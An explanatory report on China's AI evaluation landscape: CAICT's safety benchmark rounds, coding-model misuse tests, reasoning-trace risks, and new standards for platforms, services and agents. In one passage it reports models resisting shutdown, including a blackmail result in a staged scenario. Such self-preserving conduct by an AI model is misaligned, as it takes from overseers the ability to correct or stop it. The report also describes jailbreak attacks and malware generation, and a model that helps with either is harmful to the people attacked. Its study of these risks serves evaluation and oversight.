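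Companies are useful on drafting committees because they know what can be tested. Without them, a committee could easily require measurements that no laboratory can carry out, or indicators that have little to do with how customers use a model. Large drafting groups also contain rivals, who have good reason to block a rule that favours one of them. The evaluation part of GB/T 45288 has more than 70 drafting organisations, including universities and large users such as China Southern Power Grid, which gain nothing from a test that makes suppliers' models look better than they are.

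This is a good argument for involving companies in the drafting, but it addresses only part of the problem. Rivals can stop each other from gaining a special advantage and still all benefit from a test that most of them pass. A stronger safeguard would be for a laboratory that had no part in the drafting to repeat the tests, or for testers to publish pass rates. China's accreditation body has recognised the testing capability behind GB/T 45288, which gives the national track one outside check. Accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent to run a test, but not that the test is hard enough.

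### The warning of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, CAICT's AI institute warned that certain organisations were offering AI data quality assessments in CAICT's name, according to The Paper's *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026). They used pretexts such as obtaining qualifications for sending data abroad or recording data as an asset in a company's accounts. CAICT said it had authorised nobody else to provide these services.

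The warning concerned datasets, not models, but in it CAICT also describes its own role. It says it issues "independent and objective" reports to the organisations that commission them, and does not promise a result or obtain qualifications for clients, so an offer of a guaranteed pass is a clear sign of fraud. A genuine dataset assessment takes 1 to 1.5 months on average. The service also includes advice on improving the data, which is useful to clients but means that CAICT may later assess a dataset its own staff helped to improve.

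CAICT named two standards for this work, the industry standard YD/T 6486-2025 and TC609-5-2025-04. It called the second a national standard, although the number lacks the usual GB/T prefix.

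## Safety tests and newer standards, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 CAICT published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark, a recurring safety and security test for large models. CAICT runs the benchmark with a committee of AIIA, the industry alliance, and has made it the safety part of Fangsheng. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes CAICT's earlier "trusted AI" assessments as mainly testing how useful products were, for example how well they translated. Those assessments seem, in the survey's view, to have had little to do with safety.

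The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". This helps explain why a single test can cover insults, leaked company secrets and malicious code.

### The first round and its two scores

The first round put 7,343 questions to eight models. Seven came from Chinese developers, including Alibaba, SenseTime and 360, and the eighth was Llama 2 from the American company Meta. The questions fell into 12 categories:

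- **Information:** personal data, corporate secrets and intellectual property
- **Bias:** ethnicity, religion and gender
- **Dangerous or explicit content:** dangerous chemicals, pornography and violence
- **Other:** psychological pressure, public order and morality, and anti-human tendencies

Each model received two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts refusals as successes. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly would score 70 percent for responsibility and 90 percent for safety. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility, so a customer needs both scores. CAICT published the scores without saying which model received each one.

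The "anti-human" category is the one most closely related to the risk that people lose control of AI. When CAICT later described the benchmark, it placed this category with "appeals for rights" in a group called "AI consciousness". CAICT may want to know how often a model writes that it deserves rights or dislikes people, since such answers could mislead users. It may also regard the answers as evidence of what the model would do.

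CAICT may have meant appeals for "power" rather than "rights", because the two Chinese words sound the same and its infographic contains two other obvious typing errors. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers "rights" more likely, because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase for AI systems that ask for rights. Under either reading, the test is weak evidence about control, because a model can write politely about humanity and still ignore an instruction to stop when it is operating a computer.

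### Later rounds

In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods to the benchmark, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The fourth-quarter round tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against such attacks. The next update, in May 2025, reported only on hallucination, meaning output that is false or does not match what the user supplied.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, gives hallucination rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal models. These rates depend heavily on the questions. A test full of obscure facts will produce more hallucinations than one about capital cities, so a rate of 10 percent does not mean that one in ten everyday answers is false.

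By CAICT's count, the benchmark also grew from 400,000 questions in 2024 to more than a million test items by January 2026, when it covered over 20 attack methods and 30 types of risk. Version 2.0, from 2025, has five dimensions: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. The frontier-risks dimension could give more attention to loss of control, but CAICT describes no test items for it in the governance report.

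### The July 2025 test of coding models

In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 open-source coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It published the full results that November. The evaluations covered malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware.

CAICT's code test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. It was built partly from fragments of open-source projects and covers 14 kinds of programming task and 13 attack methods. CAICT gave these figures in January 2026, so the version it used in July may have been smaller.

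The main results come from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI:

| Task | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | Writes code from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without changes |
| Code-to-code | Rewrites existing code | Models resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7 percent of the time |
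| Code-to-text | Describes existing code | Models made errors, but CAICT rated the potential for misuse as lower |

If both text-to-code figures refer to the same attempts, about 29 percent of the working attack code was ready to use. The rest needed some changes, which a non-expert might not be able to make without more help from the model.

The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced attacks on their safeguards. The other 60 percent or more did not necessarily lead to working malware, because a model can accept a harmful request and still write code that fails. However, the code may work more often as models improve.

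CAICT then placed each model in a risk class:

- **Controllable risk:** one model
- **Low risk:** three models
- **Medium risk:** nine models
- **High risk:** two models

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, reproduces the detailed results for the two high-risk models in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but does not name the models. Eleven models were in the medium or high class, and DeepSeek and Zhipu together had only six models in the test, so at least five of the 11 must be Qwen models. Qwen also supplied most of the models tested, so this does not mean its models are riskier than the others.

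### How CAICT ranks the risks

CAICT published the coding results on 24 November 2025, together with a 58-page report on AI safety. The report also contains a test of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this content, which CAICT and Ant Group called a new type of content risk.

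CAICT also reports that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent, or tripled, when testers tried to provoke it. It is hard to know how serious this is without the starting rate, which could have risen from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

CAICT prioritizes risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Severe risks that are likely and already present in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are less severe but likely. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets medium-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

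This is a reasonable way to divide a limited testing budget, provided the likelihood estimate is right. If loss of control comes sooner than CAICT expects, testers will have had little time to develop methods for detecting it, though CAICT does call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

Two months later, CAICT cited evidence in its governance report that could justify a higher ranking. OpenAI's o3 had resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84 percent of runs of a staged scenario. Neither experiment shows how often models behave this way in ordinary use, but both tested what a model does, which is more informative than asking whether it wants rights.

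The November report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The newsletter calls this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT observes that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

### The 2026 round and the problem of anonymous results

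In early 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round, with tests in June and July. It promised certificates and published results. Ding gives one example from each of the five categories:

| Category | Example | What CAICT assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety | Safety of coding models | A model |
| Platform safety | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models | A platform |
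| Application safety | Safety of AI smartphones | A device and its software |
| AI-empowered security | Automated security tests with agents | A security tool |
| Infrastructure safety | "AI coding autonomy rate" | Unclear from the name |

Only the first example is clearly a test of a model. A company with a certificate from this round may therefore have passed a safety test without CAICT examining a model.

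In earlier rounds, CAICT published scores without names. A certificate names the company that passed, but a company that fails doesn't get one, so customers could end up seeing names only for the good results.

Ding has followed the benchmark since 2024. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025), he compared it with two other Chinese safety benchmarks, SuperCLUE-Safety and Flames, whose developers had last updated them in January 2024 and December 2023, respectively. CAICT was publishing new results every quarter, and Ding called its benchmark "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". He also criticised its shrinking scope, but later withdrew that criticism because he had missed the tests of coding models. He still objects that most of the reported results are anonymous.

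The praise is fair, since a benchmark that nobody updates soon becomes useless. But regular publication is most valuable when readers can compare one round with the next, and CAICT reported on a different subject each time, with attacks in late 2024, hallucination in May 2025 and code in July 2025. These rounds revealed new problems, but readers cannot tell from them whether any particular model, or the industry as a whole, became safer.

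Anonymity probably makes it easier to recruit companies. Experts interviewed for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said that companies take part largely to impress customers. They would be less willing if a bad score could appear under their name. This argument is much weaker for the 15 coding models, which were open-source, so CAICT could have tested them without the developers' cooperation. Users of these models also had the most to gain from knowing the names, because they could have switched to a safer model or added their own safeguards.

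### A second safety benchmark under MIIT

On 13 July 2026 another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build a new safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that applications were due on Tuesday, apparently the day after the notice. Such a short deadline favours organisations that already knew about the project.

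Securities Times's *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (2026) also lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures.

This project is separate from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, although both cover harmful content, bias, privacy and jailbreaks. The centre argues that current frameworks do not meet complex safety needs and that the industry needs a standardised testing platform. Neither Chen nor Securities Times mentions CAICT's test. MIIT has two institutes with similar benchmarks, so a company could face two sets of questions on the same subject. A second test could be useful if both institutes published named results, because large differences would show where the scores depend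 on the tester.

The new benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. China's national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI has exactly the same numbers. According to AI Safety in China, its five categories are:

- violations of core socialist values;
- discrimination;
- commercial misconduct;
- infringement of other people's legitimate rights and interests;
- risks specific to particular fields.

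The match is probably not a coincidence, but neither report on the benchmark mentions the national standard. The standard took effect in November 2025 and is officially only recommended, but it is close to compulsory in practice because providers of public AI services have to submit documents such as keyword libraries and test datasets when they register. If the centre did adopt the standard's list, its benchmark could matter more to developers than CAICT's, since testing for the same 31 risks would be good preparation for registration.

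It would also leave out the same risks as the national standard. An early document for that standard mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the drafters removed these before the public draft and did not restore them in the final version. The centre's "value alignment" dimension might include some of them, but it could equally refer mainly to socialist values.

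### Standards for platforms and services

MIIT approved a series of industry standards for large-model platforms in its Announcement No. 18 of 2026. CAICT led the drafting. According to Yicai's *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026), the series covers five subjects:

- data processing;
- model training;
- inference;
- scheduling of computing resources;
- operation and maintenance of computing resources.

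Four of the standards were due to take effect on 1 November 2026. Yicai does not identify the four or give their YD/T numbers. The only standard it names in full covers technical requirements for data-processing platforms.

All five subjects concern the platform around a model. They resemble the development and operation areas in the Sichuan outline, so formal industry standards may now include parts of the older assessment work, which would give those parts more authority. CAICT says the series fills a gap and gives customers an authoritative basis for choosing a platform. A customer who needs accurate answers still has to test the model separately.

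CAICT's token-service assessment covers the service a provider runs once a model is online. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and many providers charge by the token. Yicai's *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估”* (2026) lists six dimensions: model service capability, performance, trustworthiness, operations, user experience, and metering and billing. In June 2026, Huawei Cloud's model service met the requirements in all six.

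This assessment mainly evaluates a service. Two cloud companies can offer the same open-source model, but one may respond more slowly, fail more often or count tokens incorrectly. A test of the model would not find a 2 percent billing error, which matters to a customer who pays for 10 million tokens a day. The "model service capability" dimension may include some tests of the model itself, but Yicai gives no indicators or scores.

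CAICT is also leading an industry standard, still a project in January 2026, on how organisations manage the risks of AI systems. It covers staffing, procedures and risk prevention, so it would assess the company. CAICT already collects companies' own accounts of how they manage these risks. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed its AI Safety Commitments, and 18 had disclosed how they were fulfilling them. These disclosures are not test results, and CAICT suggests outside testing could help check them.

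### Standards for agents

An AI agent uses tools and carries out tasks with some independence. CAICT began evaluating agents in April 2024, but its early tests mostly measured tool use, planning and ease of use, and safety was only a small part of them.

By July 2026 China had also published GB/Z 185—2026, a national series on how agents connect with each other. Zhu (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地*, describes its subjects as trusted identity, capability descriptions, agent discovery, interaction and tool use. The series therefore does not standardise the quality of the models inside the agents.

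MIIT wants connected agents to be trustworthy, manageable and traceable, so the series gives them identity codes and credentials. If an agent orders the wrong parts for a factory, these records could help investigators identify the agent, but they would not prevent the mistake.
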